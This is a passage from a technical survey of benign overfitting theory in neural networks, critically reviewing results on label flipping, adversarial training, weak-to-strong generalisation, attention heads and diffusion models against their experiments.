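This makes the qualitative claim plausible, but the push is tiny when the learning rate is small. In the proof, the signal grows at a constant fraction of its initial rate while the noise coefficients stay level, and the calculation above seems to rule that out. The method probably needs many more steps than the theorem states.

The main synthetic experiment used $n = 200$ examples, $d = 2{,}000$ dimensions, a signal of length 2, $\sigma_p = 0.5$ and $p' = 0.1$. After 2,000 steps, ordinary gradient descent had a training loss near zero and predicted poorly. With label flips, the training loss stayed around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily. But the learning rate was 0.5, about 250 times the theorem's limit if we ignore constants and logarithms, and large steps make the random effect strong. The limits on the initial weights also imply that $d$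 must be at least about $n^4$, which is 1.6 billion here.

Huang and colleagues found the same advantage for a three-layer ReLU network, and for a VGG-16 image network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% of the labels flipped at each step. In the VGG-16 experiment, they added noise to the fine detail of the images, and the advantage grew with the amount of noise.

They describe their conditions as weaker than those of the SAM theorem because the conditions set no minimum length for the signal $\mu$. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their noise is perpendicular to $\mu$, so a filter along $\mu$ never errs, however short $\mu$ is. Under the SAM theorem's assumptions, such a filter can err.

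### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the inputs instead of the labels. An adversary may move each input by a distance of up to $b$, and the network should still classify it correctly. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst such change for every training input and then takes a gradient step on the changed inputs.

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, proved that this can overfit benignly. They use fully connected two-layer networks, including ReLU networks, and data in which signal and noise share a vector, with $\sigma_p$ about 1. For $b \le \|\mu\|$, the trained network classifies every training input as labelled, wrong labels included, even after the worst allowed change. On unchanged test inputs, its error is at most $p + 2\exp(-c\,n\|\mu\|^4/d)$, the same form as for ordinary training. On test inputs that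 the adversary has changed, the bound is

$$p + 2\exp\!\left(-c\,\|\mu\|^2\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd} - \frac{b}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\right)$$

provided that the first term in the inner bracket is at least as large as the second.

So robustness requires a stronger signal. If $b$ is a fixed fraction of $\|\mu\|$, then $n\|\mu\|^2$ has to be of order $d$, whereas accuracy on unchanged inputs only requires $n\|\mu\|^4$ to be of order $d$. In the running example, $\|\mu\|$ has to be about 100 for robustness and about 10 for accuracy on unchanged inputs. The theorem also requires $d$ to be at least a multiple of $n\|\mu\|^2$, so the guarantee for such an adversary applies only when the signal is near its upper limit.

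The changes to the training inputs barely affect the balance between signal and noise. When the initial weights are small, the worst-case changes all lie close to one direction, determined by the sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels, and training proceeds much as it would without them.

In simulations with 100 examples, 10% wrong labels and $b = 0.1\,\|\mu\|$, the networks fitted all the changed training inputs. As the theorem predicts, accuracy on unchanged test inputs fell once $d$ passed about $\|\mu\|^4$, and accuracy on changed test inputs fell once $d$ passed about $\|\mu\|^2$.

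Experiments on real images often show "robust overfitting", in which the loss on changed test inputs rises while the loss on changed training inputs keeps falling. Wang and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their result, which covers only one kind of data and limited changes. They also cite experiments in which adversarial training with small changes didn't overfit.

### Labels from a weaker model

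Wrong labels can also come from another model. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels produced by a much weaker model and found that the student outperformed its teacher. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation and studied it as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The result raises the question of why a student that can fit its teacher's mistakes doesn't simply copy them.

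Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, answer this question for a linear teacher and a two-layer ReLU convolutional student. Each input has two signal patches and one noise patch. Each class has an easy signal, which always appears with the same sign, and a hard signal $\nu$, whose sign is random. A share $p_e$ of the inputs contains only easy signals, a share $p_h$ contains only hard ones, and a share $p_b$ contains one of each.

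The teacher can't learn the hard signals, just as a linear model can't learn XOR data. It does no better than chance on hard-only inputs and classifies nearly all other inputs correctly, so its error is about $p_h/2$. The student can use some filters for $\nu$ and others for $-\nu$, and with suitable weights its error would be zero.

The student can learn the hard signal from inputs that contain both kinds of signal, because the teacher uses the easy signal to label them correctly. Inputs with only the hard signal contribute little, because half of their labels are wrong and the effects of the correct and incorrect labels roughly cancel.

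When data are scarce, so that memorised noise dominates the margins as in the 2023 theorem, the student fits all the teacher's labels. If $n_s$ is the number of examples it trains on, the outcome depends on

$$\frac{n_s\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma_p^4\,d}$$

When this quantity is above a constant, the overfitting is benign and the student's error is close to zero. When it is below a smaller constant, the error is at least $0.12\,p_h$. The threshold is the same as in 2023, but with the hard signal in place of $\mu$ and an extra factor of $p_b^2$, so if the share of useful examples halves, the student needs four times as many examples in total.

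The harmful half of the theorem doesn't show that the student fails to beat its teacher, because an error of $0.12\,p_h$ would still be only about a quarter of the teacher's $0.5\,p_h$. The theorem also assumes that $p_b$ is much larger than $p_h$, which keeps the overall share of wrong labels small.

### When the student has plenty of data

With more data, the student learns both signals before it memorises much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that if training stops early enough, the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled. Its test error is also close to zero. This resembles the first stage in Han and colleagues' theorem.

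In synthetic experiments with 2,000 dimensions and $p_h = 0.3$, the teacher reached 85.1% accuracy, about the best a linear model can do. The students behaved in three different ways:

- With 75 examples, the student fitted every label and was about as accurate as its teacher.
- With 2,000 examples, it ended up more accurate than its teacher.
- With 20,000 examples, it was almost perfect early on, but its test accuracy fell as it went on to fit the teacher's mistakes.

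Oh and colleagues present the second student as an example of benign overfitting with scarce data. Without constants and logarithms, their formulas put the end of the scarce regime at about 114 examples and the change from harmful to benign overfitting at about 148. By this estimate, no sample size in the experiment gives benign overfitting within the scarce regime, and the student with 2,000 examples is well outside that regime. The experiment does produce all three outcomes, but they match the theorems only loosely.

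They don't prove that long training hurts the third student. Their explanation is that the correctly labelled examples soon have large margins and stop contributing to the updates, while the mislabelled ones still have large loss gradients and pull the filters away from the hard signals. The student may also be imitating its teacher. The teacher's prediction on many hard-only inputs follows a fixed linear rule that depends only on the noise patch. A student with ten times as many examples as dimensions has enough data to learn that rule, and would then make the same mistakes as its teacher on new inputs.

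A test on handwritten digits shows a similar rise and fall. Oh and colleagues joined pairs of MNIST digits that were both even or both odd, and the task was to classify each pair as even or odd. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard signals, and replaced the border of each digit's image with Gaussian noise. The teacher was a small fully connected network trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a deeper convolutional network. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

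| Student's training examples | Teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% (0.45) | 84.62% (3.95) | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% (0.13) | 88.34% (1.28) | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% (1.50) | 88.46% (2.85) | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% (0.52) | 87.44% (2.73) | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% (1.39) | 86.55% (1.22) | +0.69 |

Only the gain at 1,000 examples is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The later decline fits the theory, but five runs aren't enough to establish it.

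It is also uncertain how far the advice to stop early applies to larger networks. Burns and colleagues found that stopping early helped on some language tasks. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) proposes that large image networks with competitive accuracy don't benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are wrong, and contrasts this with the theory of shallow networks.

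### A nearly useless teacher in a linear model

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) obtains a more extreme result without any feature learning. The teacher and student are both minimum-norm linear interpolators on fixed Gaussian features. The true label is the sign of a single feature, which is one of a few with high variance and stands out more among the student's features than among the teacher's. The teacher trains on $n$ true labels, and the student trains on a larger number of labels from the teacher.

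As $n$ grows, the teacher's error can approach 50% while the student's approaches zero. In one hypothetical case that satisfies the conditions, the student has $n^2$ features and the teacher $n^{1.9}$. About $n^{0.3}$ of the student's features have a variance of $n^{0.7}$, and about $n^{0.2}$ of the teacher's have a variance of $n^{0.4}$. The student then succeeds if it receives more than about $n^{1.1}$ weak labels, or about 2,000 when $n = 1{,}000$.

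The proof writes the student's output on a new input as $\lambda x_* + z$, where $x_*$ is the feature that determines the true label and $z$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The student's accuracy is then

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\lambda$$

which is 53% for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 97% for $\lambda = 10$. Even a poor teacher's labels are slightly correlated with $x_*$. Its mistakes come largely from a great many low-variance features, and minimum-norm interpolation gives those little influence on the student's predictions. With enough weak labels, the small correlation adds up and $\lambda$ grows without limit. The student fits every label it receives, and this does almost no harm.

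In simulations with $n = 50$, the teacher's accuracy was close to chance, and the student improved with more weak labels but did not jump sharply to perfect accuracy. Wu and Sahai note that the theorem describes a limit, and argue that the sharp transition depends on the true label following one of the data's principal directions exactly, which real labels rarely do.

The two theorems explain different advantages. Wu and Sahai's student starts with better features, as a pretrained model might, and could reproduce its teacher exactly. The student of Oh and colleagues starts from random weights and learns a feature that its teacher can't represent, but it needs a teacher that labels most examples correctly.

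Too much weak supervision may be a problem in both settings. Wu and Sahai's theorem holds only up to a certain number of weak labels, and they expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher once the labels far outnumber the features. The student with 20,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions had far more labels than features when its accuracy fell back towards its teacher's.

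## Trainable second layers, deeper networks and attention

The 2023 theorem covers a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained and the output weights stay fixed at $\pm1/m$. In practice, networks usually have many layers, all of them trained, and most large language models rely on attention. Some of these differences leave the threshold near $n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4 = 1$, but attention can shift it substantially.

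### Training the output weights as well

Shang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters*, trained both layers of the two-layer ReLU convolutional network. Their results distinguish two cases, according to the initial size of the output weights:

- **Large output weights:** the filters grow quickly and the output weights barely change, so training resembles the case with a fixed second layer.
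- **Small output weights:** the filters first grow until they reach a specific ratio to the output weights. Both layers then grow together and keep that ratio.

In both cases, they prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the test error, so a boundary again separates benign from harmful overfitting. Its location depends on the initial scale of the output layer as well as the SNR.

A known conservation law for ReLU networks helps to explain the two cases. Let $a_r$ be the output weight of a neuron and $w_r$ its filter. Under gradient flow,

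$$\frac{d}{dt}\|w_r\|^2 = \frac{d}{dt}a_r^2 = \frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,y_i\,a_r\big[\sigma(\langle w_r,\hat y_i\mu\rangle)+\sigma(\langle w_r,\xi_i\rangle)\big]$$

so $\|w_r\|^2 - a_r^2$ never changes. If $a_r$ starts out much larger than the filter ever becomes, it hardly moves. If both start small, they end up almost equal.

By this calculation, the 2023 network belongs to the first case. In the running example, with $n = 100$, $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma_p = 1$ and $m = 10$, the output weights are 0.1, and a filter is about 0.01 long when the margins reach 1. If the output weights were trainable, they would grow only to about 0.1005 by then, and to about 0.113 by the time the margins reach 6. If they started at 0.001, both the output weights and the filter lengths would have to reach about 0.03 before the margins reached 1.

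Training the output weights shouldn't move the threshold by itself, because the same $a_r$ multiplies both the signal and the noise that a filter learns. Very large output weights cause a different problem, because the filters can then fit the training labels with less movement. If the weights were 10 instead of 0.1, the filters could move a hundredth as far. The learned response to a signal of length 30 would drop from 0.09 to 0.0009, which is smaller than the response of about 0.01 to fresh noise from random initial filters of the largest size that the 2023 theorem allows. This small movement is the lazy regime again, and it's a plausible reason why the initial scale appears in the condition of Shang and colleagues.

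In an experiment, *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (2022) found that the last layer had less effect. The paper trained three-layer ReLU networks on 500 examples with ten-dimensional inputs and noisy numerical labels. The excess risk rose with the initial scale of the first layer but not noticeably with that of the last. The experiment had 50 times as many examples as dimensions, which is far from the 2023 setting, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

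### Deep networks in the lazy regime

Zhu and colleagues studied fully connected ReLU networks with any number of layers $L$ and $m$ neurons in each hidden layer. Each input combines signal and noise in one vector, labels are wrong at rate $p$, and SGD makes one pass over the training set, one example per step. Training stays in the lazy regime.

The main assumption is about the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs look to the untrained network. On average, two inputs from the same class must be more similar than two from different classes, by at least $C_N > 0$. Zhu and colleagues checked this on MNIST with 1,000 images per digit and found that it usually holds. The trained network's test error is then at most

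$$p + \exp\!\left(-c\,\lambda\Big(\frac{n\,\eta\,(1-2p)\,C_N}{\text{Lip}}\Big)^2\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is larger for more concentrated noise, and Lip is the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change with its input. A separate argument shows that wide enough networks can reach an arbitrarily small training loss.

The exponent can't exceed a constant times $\lambda\|\mu\|^2$, however many examples there are. Zhu and colleagues read it as growing with $n^2$, but Lip also depends on $n$. The same noise vector $z$ gives the input $z+\mu$ in one class and $z-\mu$ in the other. These inputs are $2\|\mu\|$ apart, so the outputs on them differ by at most $2\|\mu\|\cdot\text{Lip}$, and the average margin is at most $\|\mu\|\cdot\text{Lip}$. The proof shows that the average margin is at least a constant times $n\eta(1-2p)C_N$, so $n\eta(1-2p)C_N$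 is at most a constant times $\|\mu\|\cdot\text{Lip}$, which gives the limit on the exponent.

They also replace Lip with an estimate that doesn't depend on $n$, $(2\log m)^{L-1}$, and conclude that the error falls faster than in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*. The estimate can't be right for overlapping classes and large $n$. Where it does hold, it grows with depth, reaching about 36,000 for five layers of 1,000 neurons, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer deep networks.

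For regression with inputs on a sphere and $d$ proportional to $n$, the paper also bounds the excess risk by a constant multiple of the label noise variance. Zhu and colleagues call this benign overfitting, but a bound of that size also allows tempered overfitting.

Kou and colleagues had asked for a theory of deep networks outside the lazy regime, which these results don't provide. A lazy network keeps essentially the features it had at random initialisation, whereas the filters in the 2023 network turn towards the signal and the noise patches. Zhu and colleagues say their results appear difficult to extend to ordinary training. No theorem from 2025 or 2026 seems to provide such a theory for deep ReLU networks. Recent work such as Park and colleagues' fixed-dimension theorem still concerns two layers.

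### An attention head over signal and noise tokens

Theorists have made more progress with attention, the central component of the transformer architecture. A transformer receives its input as a list of vectors called tokens, which might stand for words or image patches. An attention head gives each token a weight and averages over the tokens with these weights. The simplest version has two trainable vectors, $q$ and $v$:

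$$f(X) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} s_\tau\,\langle v, x_\tau\rangle, \qquad s_\tau = \frac{e^{\langle q, x_\tau\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{\langle q, x_k\rangle}}$$

The vector $q$ determines the weights $s_\tau$ through the softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to 1. The vector $v$ determines what each token contributes to the prediction.

Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, trained this head on data much like those of the 2023 theorem. One token is the signal, $\mu_1$ for one class and $\mu_2$ for the other, where the two vectors are perpendicular and have the same length $\|\mu\|$. The other $T-1$ tokens are Gaussian noise with $\sigma_p = 1$, exactly perpendicular to both signals. A fraction $p$ of the labels is wrong, and the number of tokens $T$ is constant.

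The 2023 network sums its responses to the signal patch and the noise patch. An attention head can instead put almost all its weight on one token, which can differ between inputs. It could therefore fit the wrong labels by putting weight on the noise tokens in mislabelled examples and on the signal token in the others.

### Benign overfitting in two steps

Magen and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds such a solution in two steps. Training starts from $q = v = 0$, and the signal length is $c\sqrt{d/n}$ with $c \ge 6(T-1)$. In the running example with two tokens, that means a length of at least 600, compared with 1,000 for the noise. The noise rate must be below a small constant, and $d$ must be at least of order $n^2\log(n/\delta)/p^2$. With high probability, the head then fits every training label, and its test error is at most

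$$p + e^{-\sqrt n/2} + \exp\!\left(-C_1\,\frac{p\,d}{c^{0.1}\,n^{1.5}}\right)$$

Before the first step, $q = 0$, so all tokens have the same weight and the head is a linear classifier applied to the average token. The step adds a multiple of $\mu_1-\mu_2$ to $v$, and adds each training noise token with the sign of its example's label. The signal dominates because it appears in many examples, while each noise token appears in only one. For $c = 6$, $T = 2$ and $p = 0.05$, the signal counts about 16 times as much as an example's own noise. The head now assigns every training example to its true class, so it disagrees with the training labels only on the mislabelled examples. The vector $q$ is still 0, because $v$ was 0 before the step and the attention weights therefore had no effect on the output.

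In the second step, the mislabelled examples now have negative margins and therefore a much steeper loss, so they dominate the growth of the noise part of $v$. They also move $q$ towards their noise tokens, while the correct examples move it towards the signals. After this step, a mislabelled example has at least 97% of its weight on its noise token if $c = 6$ and $T = 2$. A correct example still has at least half of its weight on the signal token, provided $c$ is treated as a constant. The noise tokens of a new input were not in the training data, so the signal determines the prediction.

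The learning rate has to lie in a window only 2% wide. A rough calculation suggests why. After the first step, the margins are about $M$ for correctly labelled examples and $-M$ for mislabelled ones, so the loss is $e^M$ times as steep for the mislabelled examples. If $M$ is too small, their gradients are too weak to shift enough attention weight onto their noise tokens. If $e^M$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, their gradients outweigh those of the correctly labelled examples and turn $q$ away from the signals. For $p = 0.05$, this threshold is $M \approx 2.9$.

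The narrow window matters only for reaching benign overfitting in two steps. In experiments with 200 examples, 40,000 dimensions and 5% wrong labels, Magen and colleagues saw benign overfitting after two steps at one learning rate and after about 150 at a smaller one. In both cases the model learned the signal first and then fit the wrong labels. The signal had length 30, or $c \approx 2.1$, and the theorem would require at least 160 million dimensions, so the behaviour also occurs outside the theorem's range.

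### Why the threshold moves to 1/n

This theorem assumes a much stronger signal than the 2023 theorem needs. Magen and colleagues show that the stronger signal is necessary, at least for a head with the largest possible margin. They consider the $q$ and $v$ that maximise the smallest training margin under limits on the lengths of both vectors, with a generous limit for $q$. Such a head fits all the training labels. If $\text{SNR}^2$ is above a constant times $1/n$, the overfitting is benign. If it is below a smaller constant times $1/n$ and there are two tokens, the head mispredicts the true label of at least 1/16 of new inputs.

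As in the short-interpolator argument of Karhadkar and colleagues, the threshold follows from comparing two ways to fit the labels with a short $v$:

- Put all the weight on noise tokens and memorise every example. This takes $\|v\|^2 \approx n/d$.
- Use the signal token for the correct examples and memorise only the mislabelled ones. This takes $\|v\|^2 \approx 2/\|\mu\|^2 + pn/d$.

The second way is shorter when

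$$\text{SNR}^2 > \frac{2}{(1-p)\,n}$$

With $p = 0.1$, the right side is $2.2/n$. Magen and colleagues place the boundary at $2.1/n$ in a heatmap of test accuracy for heads trained by gradient descent, with five tokens, 900 dimensions and 10% wrong labels. The close agreement supports the scaling, though it may be partly luck, since those heads didn't necessarily maximise the margin.

In the running example, the signal would need a length of about 150, compared with about 10 at the 2023 threshold. Attention is a disadvantage for signals between these lengths. If $q$ stayed at zero, the head would be a linear classifier, and its threshold would be $n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4$ of order 1. It couldn't separate the tokens, so every correctly labelled example would add a little signal to $v$, even while the head mostly memorised noise. This is enough because the memorised noise mostly cancels on new inputs.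 Below the $1/n$ threshold, a maximum-margin head ignores the signal tokens during training, so it learns nothing useful from them.

The result resembles the competition between signal and noise in the powered ReLU network of Cao and colleagues, where the threshold is $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$ of order 1 and $q$ is the power of the activation. Setting $q=2$ gives the attention threshold. Above that threshold, the test-error bound for a maximum-margin head contains the terms $1/\|\mu\|^2$ and $pn/d$, which also appear in the formula of Hashimoto and colleagues for linear classifiers.

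Magen and colleagues describe a large enough SNR as both necessary and sufficient. They prove that it is necessary only for the maximum-margin head. For gradient descent, their evidence that it is necessary is the heatmap.

### Training only the attention weights

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. When $\text{SNR}^2$ is far above $1/n$, their attention head at some point in training predicts well but has fitted only the correct labels. When $\text{SNR}^2$ is far below $1/n$, it fits all the labels and still predicts well.

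The difference comes from $v$, which Sakamoto and Sato keep fixed. They assume that earlier training has already aligned it with the two signals, as when someone adapts a pretrained model by changing only its attention weights. The head therefore can't change $v$ to attach a wrong label to a noise token. It can fit a wrong label only by moving its weight to a token that $v$ already scores as the wrong class. Each input has such a token, which contains a faint copy of the other class's signal. Every token also contains noise, including the one with the main signal.

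Memorisation here means learning which token to select for each training example. If the signal is strong, the training examples together move $q$ towards the main signal token, and the mislabelled ones have too little effect to prevent this. If the signal is weaker, the selection depends on each example's own noise, so the head can select a different token for mislabelled examples.

For weak signals, good predictions arrive very late. Fitting the labels takes a moderate number of steps, but learning to select the signal token on new inputs takes longer by a factor of about

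$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n\cdot\text{SNR}^2}\right)$$

which is 22,000 when $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2 = 0.1$. As the weights approach 0 or 1, the softmax flattens and the updates shrink, so the score of the signal grows only like $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2\cdot\log t$ after $t$ steps. Longer training doesn't help the 2023 network, where only the ratio of signal to noise matters, but a softmax depends on the absolute gap between scores, which keeps growing.

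The theorem requires $\text{SNR}^2$ to be at least of order $d^{-1/4}$. It must also be below $1/n$, so the dimension $d$ must exceed $n^4$, or $10^8$ for 100 examples. Sakamoto and Sato also argue, without a full theorem, that overfitting is harmful when $\text{SNR}^2$ is far below $d^{-1/2}$. The true boundary could be lower. If the memorised noise adds up as in the 2023 network, its effect on a new token's score is about $\sqrt{n/d}\cdot\log t$, and the signal's score exceeds this when $n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4$ is above 1.

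Their simulations with 20 examples and 20% wrong labels produced three outcomes:

| Dimension | Signal length | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 100% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 100% |

In the last row, the head fitted all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones.

They also retrained the final attention layer of pretrained image and language models on data with 10% wrong labels. On AG-news, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, training loss was near zero for every sample size, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 examples to 77.6% with 1,000. On MNIST, test accuracy rose from 88.5% to 91.4%. The AG-news result looks like harmful overfitting and the MNIST result looks more benign, but it's hard to tell how much the wrong labels reduced accuracy without models trained on correct labels for comparison.

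### A vision transformer with correct labels

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, train a fuller attention layer, with separate query, key and value matrices, and keep the output layer fixed. All their labels are correct, so this is overfitting in the weaker sense that Cao and colleagues used. Each input has one signal token and several noise tokens, one of which is much stronger than the rest.

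The training loss reaches any small target $\varepsilon$ on both sides of the threshold. The test loss is close to zero if $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is at least a constant, and stays at a constant level if it is at most a constant. (As printed, both conditions include $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2 = 1$, so the constants must differ.)

The proof describes a feedback loop. When the signal token has more weight, the value matrix learns the signal faster than the noise. When the value matrix responds more to the signal, gradient descent increases the signal token's weight. The loop can also favour the noise. At the start, the signal's advantage over the noise is about the ratio of $n\|\mu\|^2$ to $\sigma_p^2d$, which is $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$.

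Jiang and colleagues conclude that transformers need fewer examples than convolutional networks when the SNR is below 1. This holds for convolutional networks with the powered ReLU but usually not for those with the plain ReLU. For an SNR of 0.01 and a million dimensions, the formulas give thresholds of about 1,000,000 examples for the cubed ReLU, 10,000 for the transformer and 100 for the plain ReLU, ignoring constants and the conditions on the dimension. For the transformer near its threshold, those conditions require $d$ to be at least of order $n^6/\varepsilon^4$, which is $10^{20}$ for 100 examples and a target loss of 0.01.

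In simulations with 2 to 20 examples, the boundary between low and high test loss followed the curve $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2 = 1{,}000$. The constant is this large because the SNR is defined using the quiet noise tokens, while the loud token's noise had 20 times their standard deviation. If the SNR is defined using the loud token instead, the constant becomes $1{,}000/20^2 = 2.5$, close to the value of 2 that the comparison of two short solutions gives for correct labels.

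The table compares the theorems, leaving out constants and logarithms. The 2023 threshold, $n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4 = 1$, is the same as $\text{SNR}^2 = 1/\sqrt{nd}$.

| | Trained parts | Signal and noise | Wrong labels | Predicts poorly when SNR² is | Predicts well when SNR² is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues | ReLU filters | separate patches | yes | below $1/\sqrt{nd}$ | $1/\sqrt{nd}$ to $1/n$ |
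| Magen and colleagues, two steps | $q$ and $v$ | separate tokens | yes | no result | above $1/n$ |
| Magen and colleagues, maximum margin | $q$ and $v$ | separate tokens | yes | below $1/n$ | above $1/n$ |
| Sakamoto and Sato | attention weights only | noise in every token | yes, fitted only below $1/n$ | below $1/\sqrt d$ (informal) | above $d^{-1/4}$ |
| Jiang and colleagues | query, key and value matrices | separate tokens, one louder | none | below $1/n$ | above $1/n$ |

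### Why diffusion models are different

Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that diffusion models, which generate most AI images, can't overfit benignly in most practical settings. One might expect otherwise, because they use networks similar to those in the label-predicting models above and a loss that looks like regression.

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise that has been added, at many strengths, to its training images. The ideal network computes the score $\nabla\log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the probability density of real images with noise of level $t$. But there are only $n$ training images, so the function with the lowest training loss is the score of a different density, $\hat p_t$, which is the density of those $n$ images with noise of level $t$. If a model computes this second score exactly, it generates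 copies of its training images.

Benign overfitting would require one function to be close to the scores of both $\hat p_t$ and $p_t$. At low noise levels this is impossible without an enormous training set, because $\hat p_t$ concentrates on $n$ separate points while $p_t$ doesn't. Farghly and colleagues prove that the training and test errors, measured as squared distances from the two scores, add up to at least half the expected squared distance between the scores. For data with a smooth density, this bound grows without limit as the noise level goes to zero.

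This happens because the denoising loss determines the best function everywhere. The loss averages over all noisy versions of every training image, and Gaussian noise reaches every point in space. In classification or regression, the loss depends only on the function's values at the training inputs, so a model can fit wrong labels using spare directions or narrow spikes.

A linear model shows the difference. With $n$ examples in $d > n$ dimensions, linear regression with $d$ outputs has a $d(d-n)$-dimensional family of solutions that fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm can predict well. Linear score matching has only one solution, the negative inverse of the training data's covariance matrix after adding noise. Suppose the data have variance 1 in every direction and the added noise has variance 0.01. In a direction that no training image covers, the added noise is the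 only variation, so the solution has a slope of −100, while the correct slope is about −0.99. Its squared error in that direction is 10,000 times that of a model that always outputs zero.

For nonlinear models, Farghly and colleagues bound the required sample size. With the weighting of noise levels that corresponds to a standard likelihood bound, small training and test errors together imply

$$n \ge \big(8\,\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt d\big)^{-d'/2}$$

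where $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the smallest noise level used and $d'$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. With $d = 3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, $\sigma_\epsilon^2 = 2\times10^{-7}$ and $d' = 30$, this is about 35 billion images. But common implementations stop at noise variances of about $2\times10^{-5}$ or higher, and the right side is then below 1, so the bound excludes nothing. The claim about practical settings therefore rests more on the linear analysis and the experiments than on this formula.

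The experiments used image-generating networks of increasing size, each trained to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. Small networks produced poor images, medium-sized ones generalised, and large ones reproduced training images. As network size increased, test error fell and then rose, following the U-shaped curve of classical theory.

Large diffusion models still work well in practice, and Farghly and colleagues give two reasons why these models don't fit their training data this closely. First, one network usually handles all noise levels, so its output can't change abruptly between them. In the linear model, this has the same effect as a ridge penalty. Second, training usually stops before the network has memorised the images. When Farghly and colleagues stopped training at the best moment, the test error no longer grew with the size of the network.
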